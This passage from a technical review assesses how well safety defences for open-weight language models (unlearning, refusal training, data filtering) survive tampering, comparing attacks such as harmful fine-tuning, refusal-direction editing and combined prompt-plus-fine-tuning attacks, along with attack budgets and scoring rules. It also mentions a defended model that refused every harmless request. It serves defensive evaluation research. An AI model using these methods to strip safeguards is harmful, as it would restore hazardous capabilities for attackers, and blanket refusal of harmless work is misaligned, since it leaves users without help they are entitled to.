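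The source of the knowledge therefore changes the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. Gradient difference removes the birthday information and RMU hides it, but both methods mostly hide pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one inserted dataset and left the question open.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers another reason for the poor results on pretrained knowledge. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning never raised WMDP accuracy above its level when the unlearning began to damage other abilities. Damage of as little as 0.1% could be enough to make further unlearning reversible. On this account, Deeb and Roger's methods failed because the 5% loss they were allowed was far too much. That may be right about the pretrained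 facts, but it doesn't explain why the results for the birthdays were different, since the same 5% loss was allowed there.

More direct evidence comes from models that process images. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, paired real faces with synthetic people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then ran NPO with identical settings on each. The inserted knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. They also give a theoretical reason. Inserted knowledge can in principle be free to remove, because the developer could return to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that lowering the target score by $\gamma$ costs other knowledge at least

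$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The bound follows if the weights have to move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$ to achieve the drop, and if moving them a distance $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$ elsewhere. The second condition already implies that any large move does harm, so the proof explains the observed difference without being strong independent evidence for it.

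Even among facts learned in fine-tuning, how a model learned a fact also affects how easily it can be unlearned. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same facts about invented people in different wordings. Facts presented in several paraphrases were easier to unlearn, while those in the same paragraph as facts the model should keep were harder. Pretraining data has both properties, so these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger there, and Wu and colleagues leave that to future work. For now, a TOFU result is weak evidence about unlearning hazardous biology, however many methods or models it covers.

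### What a comparison across families should measure

Testers should score every defence separately on refusal and knowledge. They can measure refusal with open-ended requests. Before measuring knowledge, they should remove the refusals, so that a model trained to answer "I don't know" isn't counted as lacking the knowledge. The knowledge to be removed should be something the model learned in pretraining, though TOFU, which fine-tunes models on invented facts, remains useful for checking metrics.

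The knowledge questions need several formats. When Chew and colleagues applied RMU to LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images, its accuracy on the subjects it was meant to forget fell from 75% to 5% on questions with an image, but only from 80% to 74% on text-only questions. A benchmark with only image questions would have recorded an almost complete success.

Tests should include generated answers because attackers want explanations and plans, but word overlap is a bad way to grade them. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "soccer" when the expected answer is "association football", which exact matching counts as forgotten. A language model can grade such answers better, though it also makes mistakes.

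Testing whether a skill has been removed requires tasks that the model either completes or does not, like Proud and Fram's Perl problems. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method won't work for skills, because practising half of a skill teaches the other half. A tester can instead retrain the unlearned model and a similar model that never had the skill in the same way, and measure how much faster the unlearned one improves. Testers should run all of these tests on the weights as released, and again on the attacked weights at the numerical precision an attacker would use.

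The objection to testing in more formats is that it adds computation and noise. Each additional format has to be run on every defended model after every attack, and *TamperBench* already used a 560-question subset of MMLU-Pro to save computation. Small tests are also imprecise. Deeb and Roger report an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points in their accuracies, based on two runs of 157 questions each.

A worst-case criterion makes the noise a bigger problem because it selects the highest measurement. Suppose a model has the same true score in six formats, and each measurement has the standard error implied by Deeb and Roger's figure, about 2.8 points. The highest of six independent measurements will then exceed the true score by about 3.6 points on average. A defence tested in six formats would therefore look weaker than an identical one tested in two. The tester can correct for this by using half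 of the questions to find the worst format and the other half to measure the score in it, but this leaves fewer questions for each step.

Less testing is needed if the aim is only to find out whether a defence passes. A score above the threshold in one format is enough to fail it, so the tester can start with quick multiple-choice questions and save the programming tasks for defences that pass those. Ranking the defences by their worst scores still requires testing all of them in every format.

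## Measuring the attacker's effort

A post-attack score means little without the attack budget behind it, because every defence gives way to an attacker who can afford to train for long enough. Of the two ways to rank defences, by the score at a fixed budget or by the budget needed to reach a fixed score, the second measures tamper resistance more directly. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after an attack $a$ has used $t$ units of effort, $M$ the score on the removed ability and $\tau$ the score that counts as recovery. The recovery time under one attack, and the resistance to a whole set of attacks $A$, are

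$$T_a(\theta) = \min\{t : M(\theta_t) \ge \tau\}, \qquad R(\theta) = \min_{a \in A} T_a(\theta)$$

Adding an attack to $A$ can lower $R$ but never raise it, so the measured resistance is an upper bound on the true resistance. If a run stops at 500 steps without reaching $\tau$, the tester knows only that this attack needs more than 500 steps.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so an attack that taught a model only this trick would pass any threshold up to 46%. They therefore removed the 405 of the 1,273 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, and they also ran a version without options. Attacking their models by disturbing the internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without options.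 They suspect that the attack had brought out a knack for multiple-choice tests.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

Papers on tamper resistance count effort in at least six units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the weights | How much text each update uses |
| Examples | Passages or questions in the attacker's data | Their length, and how often the attacker reuses them |
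| Tokens | Text processed during the attack | The size of the model and the quality of the text |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations | The work of finding data and designing the attack |
| Money | Whatever the attacker pays for | Data and tools that other people share for free |
| Attempts | Complete attacks, of which the attacker keeps the best | The size of each attack |

Steps are the most common unit and the easiest to misread, because the amount of text per step varies between attacks. In several of the attacks that Che and colleagues ran, each step used 8 passages of up to 512 tokens, or at most 4,096 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens per step. Sixteen steps cover at most about 66,000 tokens in the first case and about 524,000 in the second. Che and colleagues also ran an attack with a single step of 64 passages, which raised the WMDP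 score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. That attack used one-sixteenth as many steps as an attack with 16 steps of 8 passages, but it processed half as much text.

The number of examples can also be ambiguous. An attacker who trains twice on 64 passages has used 64 examples or 128, depending on whether repeats count. Che and colleagues give limits of 16 steps and 128 examples for their fine-tuning attacks in the main text, but their appendix lists attacks with up to 50 steps and 400 examples.

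Switching between units can even make results appear to disagree. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps at best. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps is 4,800 examples. The difference in units could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since outside testers have undone many defences within a few dozen steps.

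Tokens are a better guide to computation than steps, because the computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, while pretraining the same model used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. Pretraining took only about 13 times as many steps as the attack (about 131,000, compared with up to 10,000), because each pretraining step covered more than four million tokens.

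Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about 100 dollars at an assumed rental price of three dollars per processor-hour. Neither sum would deter a serious attacker. Both descriptions can be right, because a thousand steps of only 4,096 tokens each would take about 13 minutes on the same machines.

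Data may cost an attacker more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and they infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time, on good training material. An attacker who gets hold of an existing dataset pays nothing. Some defences also fail without any hazardous data. When O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by rerouting and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A benchmark should set separate limits for hazardous and harmless data, because only hazardous data is likely to be scarce.

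The number of attempts multiplies every other measure of the attacker's effort. *TamperBench* allowed 40 configurations per attack, and if each had run for 1,000 steps, the attacker's budget would have been 40,000 steps, however few the successful run needed. Someone who has downloaded a model can fail in private as often as they like. Other attacks involve no training steps. Removing the internal direction behind refusal, for example, takes one calculation on the weights, so it can be compared with fine-tuning only by computation, money or number of attempts.

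No single unit is enough to measure the attacker's effort, but readers could convert between units if papers reported the number of training steps, the tokens per step, the number of distinct examples and whether they were hazardous, the total computation (including failed attempts), and the size of the model.

### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the pretraining data is outside the five families because it happens before there is a finished model to defend. It is still a useful reference point because a filtered model shows how long an attacker needs to teach the material more or less from scratch.

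O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, one of them on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. For a second filtered model, they used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the term list would have discarded. On the 868 WMDP biology questions left after guessable ones were removed, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, with no visible loss on unrelated tests. The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full question set.

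O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models in two passes over 24,453 documents from the WMDP forget set. The filtered models resisted throughout the attack, and the researchers report that they outperformed defences added after training by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

That factor comes from comparing filtering with very few alternatives. The defences added after training were rerouting and rerouting combined with LAT, which cover activation noising and adversarial training in the forms that earlier tests had recommended. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because training it is compute-intensive and delicate, so the comparison includes no meta-learning. It also omits pruning and specialised objectives. They report the average of four attack runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one.

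The number of steps depends heavily on the attack, even for filtering. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning test of ten defences, the filtered model lasted only 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can run a few thousand more. The benefit of filtering also seems confined to knowledge, since it did not consistently help when they attacked models that another group had filtered for toxic and harmful text.

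### Identical behaviour, different recovery times

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October 2026, disputes what *Deep Ignorance* shows. Domenic Rosati, who also led the test of ten defences, and seven co-workers made a quick change to the weights of the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one. The change requires no training or data and, in exact arithmetic, leaves every output the same, but it alters how fast fine-tuning proceeds. They used it to speed up fine-tuning of the filtered model and slow down fine-tuning of the unfiltered one, then trained each version on 1,172 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others.

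| Version of the model | Steps to 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the sped-up filtered model does as well as the unfiltered one, so filtering's advantage disappears. The slowed unfiltered model takes longer than the filtered one, which reverses the advantage. According to the paper, filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account.

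The evidence does not yet support that conclusion. If an attacker can make the change without extra effort, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, and the experiment has no sped-up version of the unfiltered one. On the other questions, which test more than memory, the sped-up filtered model still ended six points behind. That gap is uncertain, because a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points and there were only three runs per version. The attack was also small. It used 293 steps of the simplest kind of gradient descent on exam questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati's group measured accuracy every 25 steps, so the original difference in speed, 125 steps versus 150, is a single measurement interval.

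The general point holds despite these objections, as a toy model from the same paper shows. The model's output is $abx$, where $x$ is an input of 1 or −1 and $a$ and $b$ are its two weights. The attacker wants the output to equal $x$, so the product $ab$ has to reach 1. The output is always zero both when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and when $a = b = 0$. In the first case, one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, which produces the output the attacker wants. In the second, both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights. By the definition above, the second model has infinite resistance to this attack, even though nudging either weight by hand would immediately allow training to proceed.

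Recovery time therefore depends on how a model stores its function as well as on what it knows. A developer could even submit a model altered to slow recovery and rank higher on a benchmark without removing any knowledge. Including such low-effort preparation in the attack set $A$ fixes this, because $R$ then reflects the fastest-recovering version of the model that an attacker can reach.

Slow recovery is also poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because unlearning can apparently leave it slower to train than if it had never learned the material. In a further experiment, the same group made a small BERT model unlearn the difference between two categories of news. The model took 252 steps on average to recover, while a copy that had never been taught the categories took only 75. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught copy was much worse at the categories that the unlearned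 model was supposed to keep. In one paired run, a change that preserved the unlearned model's behaviour cut its recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

### When in training the material appears

Two models can also hold the same information but give an attacker different starting points. *Removing Information Content* proves this with a model whose only parameter, $\theta$, is also its output. Training on an example with label $y$ minimises $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$.

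Suppose the model's parameter $\theta$ starts at 0 and is trained with a step size of one half. One harmful example has the label $Y$, which is either 1 or −1, and all the safe examples have the label 0. The harmful example moves $\theta$ from 0 to $Y/2$, and each safe example after it halves $\theta$. Training therefore ends at $Y/2$ if the harmful example comes last, and at $Y/2048$ if ten safe examples follow it. In both cases the sign of $\theta$ equals $Y$, so the weights contain the same information about the harmful example.

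The attacker now fine-tunes on the harmful example with a step size $\gamma$. Each step multiplies the distance to $Y$ by $1-\gamma$ and therefore the loss by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Starting from a loss $\ell_0$, the number of steps needed to reach a threshold $\epsilon$ is

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{\log(\ell_0/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The starting loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\frac{1}{2})^2 = 0.125$ when the harmful example came last, and almost exactly 0.5 when it came early. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attacker needs 12 steps in the first case and 19 in the second.

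The same numbers show why it is risky to say that one defence is two or three times as resistant as another. The ratio of recovery times depends on the loss the attacker has to reach, so that threshold should be stated with the ratio. Nineteen steps is 58% more than twelve. If the attacker has to reach a loss of 0.0001 instead, the two cases take 34 and 41 steps. The difference is still seven steps, but that is now an increase of only 21%.

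The pattern also appears in real models, although their training is far messier. Rosati's group trained a language model with 160 million parameters on a fixed amount of target text at different points in a longer run. Recovery tended to be faster when the text had appeared later in the run. A defence that ends with long training on harmless data might therefore slow recovery somewhat without removing anything. Testers can check for this by giving the undefended model the same extra training.

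### What the choice of attack can hide

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested defences of refusal, mainly against attacks that estimate the internal direction behind refusal and edit it out of the weights. INSEP, their own defence, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along that direction, which leaves the attacker with a poor estimate. They compared it with six other defences on eight models, but left fine-tuning attacks out of the main evaluation. Their reason is in the table, which shows StrongREJECT scores for a Llama model with one billion parameters. A higher score means more useful answers to harmful requests, and the last column is the higher of the two scores.

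| Defence | After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning | After the worst direction-editing attack | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| AMRA | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| INSEP | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Booster | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ART | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| ReFAT | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LAT | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| No defence | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

After fine-tuning, every defence scores within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven are worse than no defence. Under the direction-editing attacks, scores span 0.70 across the seven defences, or 0.83 with the undefended model included. LAT's near-zero score is worthless because that model also refused every harmless request in the test.

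Brugere and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not distinguish between defences and that a comparison can omit it. Omitting it is reasonable when ranking defences against direction editing, but it would be a mistake for a developer who is about to publish weights, because the attacker can choose fine-tuning. A defence's resistance is its minimum over attacks, so an attack that beats every defence sets that minimum for all of them. In the last column, the seven defences lie within 0.09 of one another, and the large advantage that ART and INSEP had over Booster and ReFAT under direction editing disappears.

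If every defence fails a test, allowing the attacker fewer steps can still show how the defences differ. A hundred steps may be far past the point where those differences appear. Rosati and colleagues found that removed knowledge took between 20 and 66 steps to recover, and a single measurement at step 100 would have missed this variation. Defences of refusal may differ less, since Proud and Fram's models had lost most of their refusals by step eight. Testers can check by measuring at several step counts, starting with very small ones.

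Attacks within one class can also give different results. Averaged over the eight models, LAT's harm score was 0.04 under one direction-editing attack and 0.51 under another, which searches automatically for the best edit. LAT would look like the best of the seven defences under the first attack but mediocre under the second. The automatic search was the strongest of the five attacks against most of the defences but among the weakest against INSEP. Brugere and colleagues expected this, because the search relies on the estimate that INSEP spoils. An attack that removes several local directions worked better against INSEP.

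### Attacks that a defence has already rehearsed

Some defences, such as adversarial training and meta-learning, simulate an attack during training. Testing them with the same attack can show that the training worked, but not whether the protection extends to other attacks. TAR's protection, for example, did not extend to parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

An attack that INSEP was not trained against can differ only slightly from one that it was. INSEP's training hides the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, where most attacks of this kind look for it. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the harm score was 0.04 when the attacker looked there and 0.13 when they looked one token earlier. When the attacker could search the last five tokens, the worst-case score rose to 0.33. Brugere and colleagues then trained a version that covered all five positions, which lowered the worst-case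 score to 0.13. That is a real improvement, but the model has now been trained against the five-token search too, so the next tester needs a different attack.

A benchmark can record which classes of attack each defence was trained against and report two results for it, one for those classes and one for all other attacks. Excluding every attack that any defence was trained against wouldn't work, because TAR is trained against ordinary fine-tuning, which any serious test must include. Pruning and RMU don't involve training against simulated attacks, so all their results would fall in the second group. If TAR beat RMU only on the attacks it was trained against, a developer would know that its advantage depends on correctly predicting what attackers will do.

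Longer versions of rehearsed attacks and new classes of attack are both useful tests because they measure different things. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps tests whether the protection lasts, while pruning or activation attacks test whether it extends to other kinds of attack. Combined attacks can also defeat defences that help against single ones. Rerouting stopped models from using a biology passage in the prompt, and filtering slowed fine-tuning. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passage, every defence and combination of defences they tested failed.

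### Could a smaller set of attacks be enough?

Every additional attack has to be run on every defended model, so it would help to know which attacks are redundant. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems. The best evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who measured how much each of 11 attacks raised the WMDP scores of 65 models. They applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of these scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three components explained 89% of the variation. In a separate experiment with nine models trained to refuse, three components explained 96%, although that is less surprising with so few models.

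If eleven attacks carry roughly three attacks' worth of information, a tester could drop several of them, most naturally the five prompt-based ones. Their results correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), and the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on hazardous or related biology texts did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. Prompt searches are also among the most compute-intensive attacks. Che and colleagues counted between 5,000 and 26,000 passes through the model for one such search, but at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes for a fine-tuning attack. The fine-tuning attacks are harder to drop because LoRA and full fine-tuning often gave different results. A small suite would therefore need both, plus perhaps one attack on the activations and a run of harmless fine-tuning.

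This shouldn't be treated as settled, because the 65 models are mostly successive snapshots of eight training runs on a single base model, so the analysis rests on far fewer than 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues also weighted each model by its unlearning score, which penalises lost utility. The best TAR model scored 0.09 and the best rerouting model 0.96, so TAR, the only method that trained against simulated fine-tuning, had almost no influence on the components. A suite chosen this way therefore suits defences that don't simulate an attacker.

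Explained variation is also the wrong target for a worst-case test. Suppose the entries in the table typically differ from their column's average by 15 points, and one attack restores 40 points in a model that had resisted every other attack. That entry would account for about 1% of the total variation, so an analyst who kept three components could easily discard it. Yet it is the most important number in the table for anyone planning to release that model.

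Che and colleagues also tested their approach on a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 of 65 models, but the correlations were weaker. On a different set of biology questions, the results of most tampering attacks did little to predict which models would do badly. A small suite is therefore best used for screening, so that only the defences that pass it need to be tested against the full set.

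No such analysis can account for adaptive attacks. SpecDef stopped every ordinary attack that Rosati and colleagues tried, so its row in a table like Che's would have been almost all zeros, and nobody could have predicted from any combination of columns that enlarging the model would defeat it. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who re-optimises the refusal direction on the defended model, and they say that INSEP makes such attacks take more effort without ruling them out.

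The effort behind an adaptive attack is hard to measure because much of it is an expert's time. A benchmark could give the same team the same number of days and the same computing budget for each defence, along with the defence's paper and code. It should then report the effort of designing the attack separately from the resources needed to run it, because anyone who copies the finished attack only has to run it.

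## Damage to other abilities and how a score weighs it

Destroying the model would be the surest way to score well on a test that measured only safety. A model that produces nonsense cannot help anyone build a weapon. It scores at chance on WMDP, or lower if its answers are unreadable, and its replies to harmful requests are too empty for StrongREJECT to count them as harmful.

The damage is not always obvious from a single number. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues examined the defended models that had lost most of their MMLU-Pro score. In 22% of its answers, the released TAR model wrote out one of the options instead of giving its letter. A model defended with CTRL kept repeating the answer to a worked example in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data, without CTRL's curation procedure, had the same effect, so the data or the training settings may be the cause rather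 than the defence. The T-Vaccine model copied examples or stopped before answering, and it refused too often when the prompt contained no examples. T-Vaccine's designers had measured utility only after fine-tuning the model for a particular task, so they may not have intended it to work well before that.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. When Che and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its MMLU score fell only from 64% to 52%, but its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.13. Hossain and colleagues defend their reliance on MMLU-Pro by reporting that when tampering lowered its score by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by a tenth or more in 79% to 89% of cases. A large fall on MMLU-Pro is therefore a good sign of wider damage, but a stable score does not guarantee that the other abilities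 are intact.

Testers need to measure utility both before and after the attack. If utility is already lower before the attack, every honest user gets a worse model, so the loss counts against the defence. Any further loss during the attack counts against the attacker, who wanted a capable model without safeguards.

The check after the attack also needs a suitable baseline. *TamperBench* compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack and allows it to lose a tenth of its score. The undefended Llama model scored about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, so an attack on it must leave a score of at least 0.405. The TAR model started at 0.18, so an attack on it must leave only 0.162, not far above the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten options. Requiring 0.405 of both models would make TAR look more resistant, partly because the defence had already damaged the model. A shared minimum score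 for attacked models therefore makes sense only if the damage from the defence itself is also limited.

The floor shouldn't be too high either, because an attacker could use the tampered model only for the questions that other models refuse and use an undamaged model for everything else. Hossain and colleagues accept that a successful attack doesn't have to preserve utility, and they use their limit mainly to screen out broken models.

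### Four scoring rules

Che and colleagues subtract the damage from the removal. Let $W$ be the WMDP score and $U$ the utility, with $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the defended ones. Their unlearning score is

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = \frac{\big[W(\theta_0) - W(\theta)\big] - \big[U(\theta_0) - U(\theta)\big]}{W(\theta_0) - W_{\text{random}}}$$

where $W_{\text{random}}$ is the score from guessing. Utility is a weighted average: a quarter MMLU, a quarter AGIEval (another multiple-choice test) and half MT-Bench, which gets the most weight because it is the only one that measures fluency. An unchanged model scores 0, and a model that can only guess on WMDP but has lost nothing else scores 1. One point of lost utility cancels one point of removed knowledge. The formula contains no attack.

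*TamperBench* limits the attacker's damage instead. With $A$ for the attacks and configurations tried, and $\text{SR}$ for the StrongREJECT score, the worst case is

$$H(\theta) = \max_{a \in A}\; \text{SR}\big(a(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U\big(a(\theta)\big) \ge 0.9\, U(\theta)$$

This score does not include the damage done by the defence, so Hossain and colleagues report that damage separately. Allowing the attacker a loss of 20% instead of 10% raised the harm scores further, most of all for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

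Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model through the whole attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, they argue, even if both end up in the same state. Their tamper resistance integral is

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot \text{Capability}(t)\; dt$$

Here $t$ is the attack step, safety is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. Multiplying at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe and capable at different times. Suppose a model has safety 1 and capability 0 for the first half of the attack, and the reverse for the second half. Multiplying its two averages would give 0.25, while the average of the products is 0.

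Matched damage starts from a limit $\delta$. The tester tunes each method $m$ within that limit and compares only what happens under attack:

$$R_\delta(m) = \min_{h:\; D(\theta_{m,h}) \le \delta}\;\; \max_{a \in A}\; M\big(a(\theta_{m,h})\big)$$

where $h$ stands for the method's settings, $D$ for the measured damage and $M$ for the score on the removed ability. A method gains nothing by doing less damage than the limit allows, and no amount of resistance makes up for exceeding it.

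### One table, five winners

Che and colleagues' published figures show how much the rule matters. The losses in this table are differences from the undefended model, and the weighted loss uses the unlearning score's weights.

| Method | MMLU lost | Conversation lost | Weighted utility lost | Unlearning score | WMDP after the worst tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
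| ELM | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.01 | 0.00 | under 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| TAR | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Rerouting has the best unlearning score, at 0.96. A developer who looks only for the lowest WMDP score after an attack would choose TAR, at 0.36, although it has the worst unlearning score. If the developer allows a loss of at most 0.05 on MMLU and 0.10 in conversation, TAR and gradient difference are excluded, and RMU has the lowest remaining WMDP score, at 0.57. But RMU's losses exactly equal both limits. Tightening the MMLU limit to 0.04 excludes RMU, ELM and RepNoise, and the lowest remaining score is then 0.64, shared by PB&J and RMU with LAT. Five of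 the eight methods therefore come first, or tie for first, under some defensible rule.

Putting the post-attack score into a formula like Che's does not settle the matter either. Suppose the developer counts how far WMDP stays below the original 0.70 after the attack, and subtracts $w$ times the weighted utility loss:

$$\big[0.70 - W_{\text{attacked}}\big] - w\,\big[U(\theta_0) - U(\theta)\big]$$

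With $w = 1$, RMU scores $0.13 - 0.06 = 0.07$ and TAR scores $0.34 - 0.38 = -0.04$. TAR leads if $w$ is below about 0.66, RMU leads from there to about 1.3, and PB&J leads above that. The right value of $w$ depends on how dangerous the targeted ability is and how much people need the model's other abilities, and no experiment on the model's weights can determine it.

These re-rankings show how the rules work, but they are not a fair comparison of the methods, because Che and colleagues' figures cover only the version of each method with the highest unlearning score. A gentler version of RMU might have passed the 0.04 limit and still beaten 0.64 under attack, and a harsher version of rerouting might have resisted better. To apply each rule properly, one would have to choose again from all 65 models, which is feasible because Che and colleagues published 64 of them. The published figures are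 also rounded to two decimals, and RMU meets one limit so narrowly that rounding could change whether it passes.

### TamperTest's ranking

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models with their integral. They ran four kinds of fine-tuning attack for 500 steps each and tested the models every 100 steps on 100 questions per benchmark. The published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages over the attack rather than areas measured in steps.

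Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special tamper defence, came first with 0.358. A Llama model defended with LAT scored 0.321, undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and a Llama model defended with rerouting scored 0.297. TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text. Both figures are below the next lowest score, 0.194.

The defended models were not all built for this test. The paper's example configuration lists Lapis Labs' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2* as the TAR model, a version meant to lack hazardous biology knowledge. The rerouting model it lists is from Gray Swan AI and, as Che and colleagues explain, was trained to answer harmful requests with incoherent text. Dahlgren and Muhamed do not name their LAT model, but the released one that Che and colleagues tested was trained to refuse harmful requests. The rerouting and LAT models scored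 about the same as an undefended model, as would be expected, since multiple-choice biology questions hardly ever trigger refusals.

Dahlgren and Muhamed nevertheless conclude that LAT strikes the best balance of the three defences and outperforms the undefended baseline. LAT leads the baseline by 0.005, but the baseline's score moved by 0.022 when they halved the amount of text per attack step. The result is therefore no evidence that LAT protects biology knowledge. The baseline is also a different model, since the defended ones derive from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

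TAR's two average scores are also poor measures of what the model still knew, although TAR did damage it. Its average safety of 0.917 means that it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its average capability of 0.144 is also lower than guessing would normally produce. Most likely, the grader often found no readable answer, the same fault that Hossain and colleagues saw in a TAR model. According to *TamperBench*, TAR scored nearly 55% on MMLU before any attack in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests.

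The integral itself has weaknesses that better checkpoints would not fix. A model that guesses on every question gets $0.75 \times 0.25$, or about 0.19. An undefended model that scores 70% on WMDP and 65% on the capability tests gets almost the same score, $0.30 \times 0.65$, or about 0.20. A model that starts with little biology knowledge also gets credit for that throughout the attack, so comparing different starting models does not separate lack of knowledge from resistance. Phi-3-Mini's first place may reflect either.

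A defence also scores higher if the model keeps its general abilities during the attack. Self-destructing models, and any other defence that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, would therefore lose points when they worked. Dahlgren and Muhamed include this in their definition of tamper resistance, which requires that general abilities degrade little during adversarial fine-tuning. That requirement makes sense for a customer who fine-tunes a model for harmless work, but when an attacker does the fine-tuning, the loss of those abilities is desirable.

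### RepSelect: matched damage in practice

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) gives the most developed comparison at matched damage and proposes a new unlearning method of the same name. It reports that on biology text, a model's hidden states vary most along a fairly small number of directions, which carry much general content. When the researchers translated some of these directions into words, they got terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", but also "the" and "in". Ordinary unlearning concentrates its changes on these directions, which disturbs the model's handling of ordinary text, and an attacker's fine-tuning works along the same ones. Of the weight change that fell within the strongest few hundred directions in Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 accounted for 34% in the attacker's fine-tuning, 33% to 41% in existing unlearning methods, and about 6% in RepSelect.

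RepSelect edits only the feed-forward part of each layer, in four steps.

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, so that the model displays the unwanted behaviour openly.
2. With the adapter in place, go through the forget set once and add up the gradients that would raise the model's error on it, without changing the weights.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in this total and shrink the gradient along them.
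4. Remove the adapter and change the weights once, using the shrunken gradient.

For an input vector $a$, the shrinking works as follows:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

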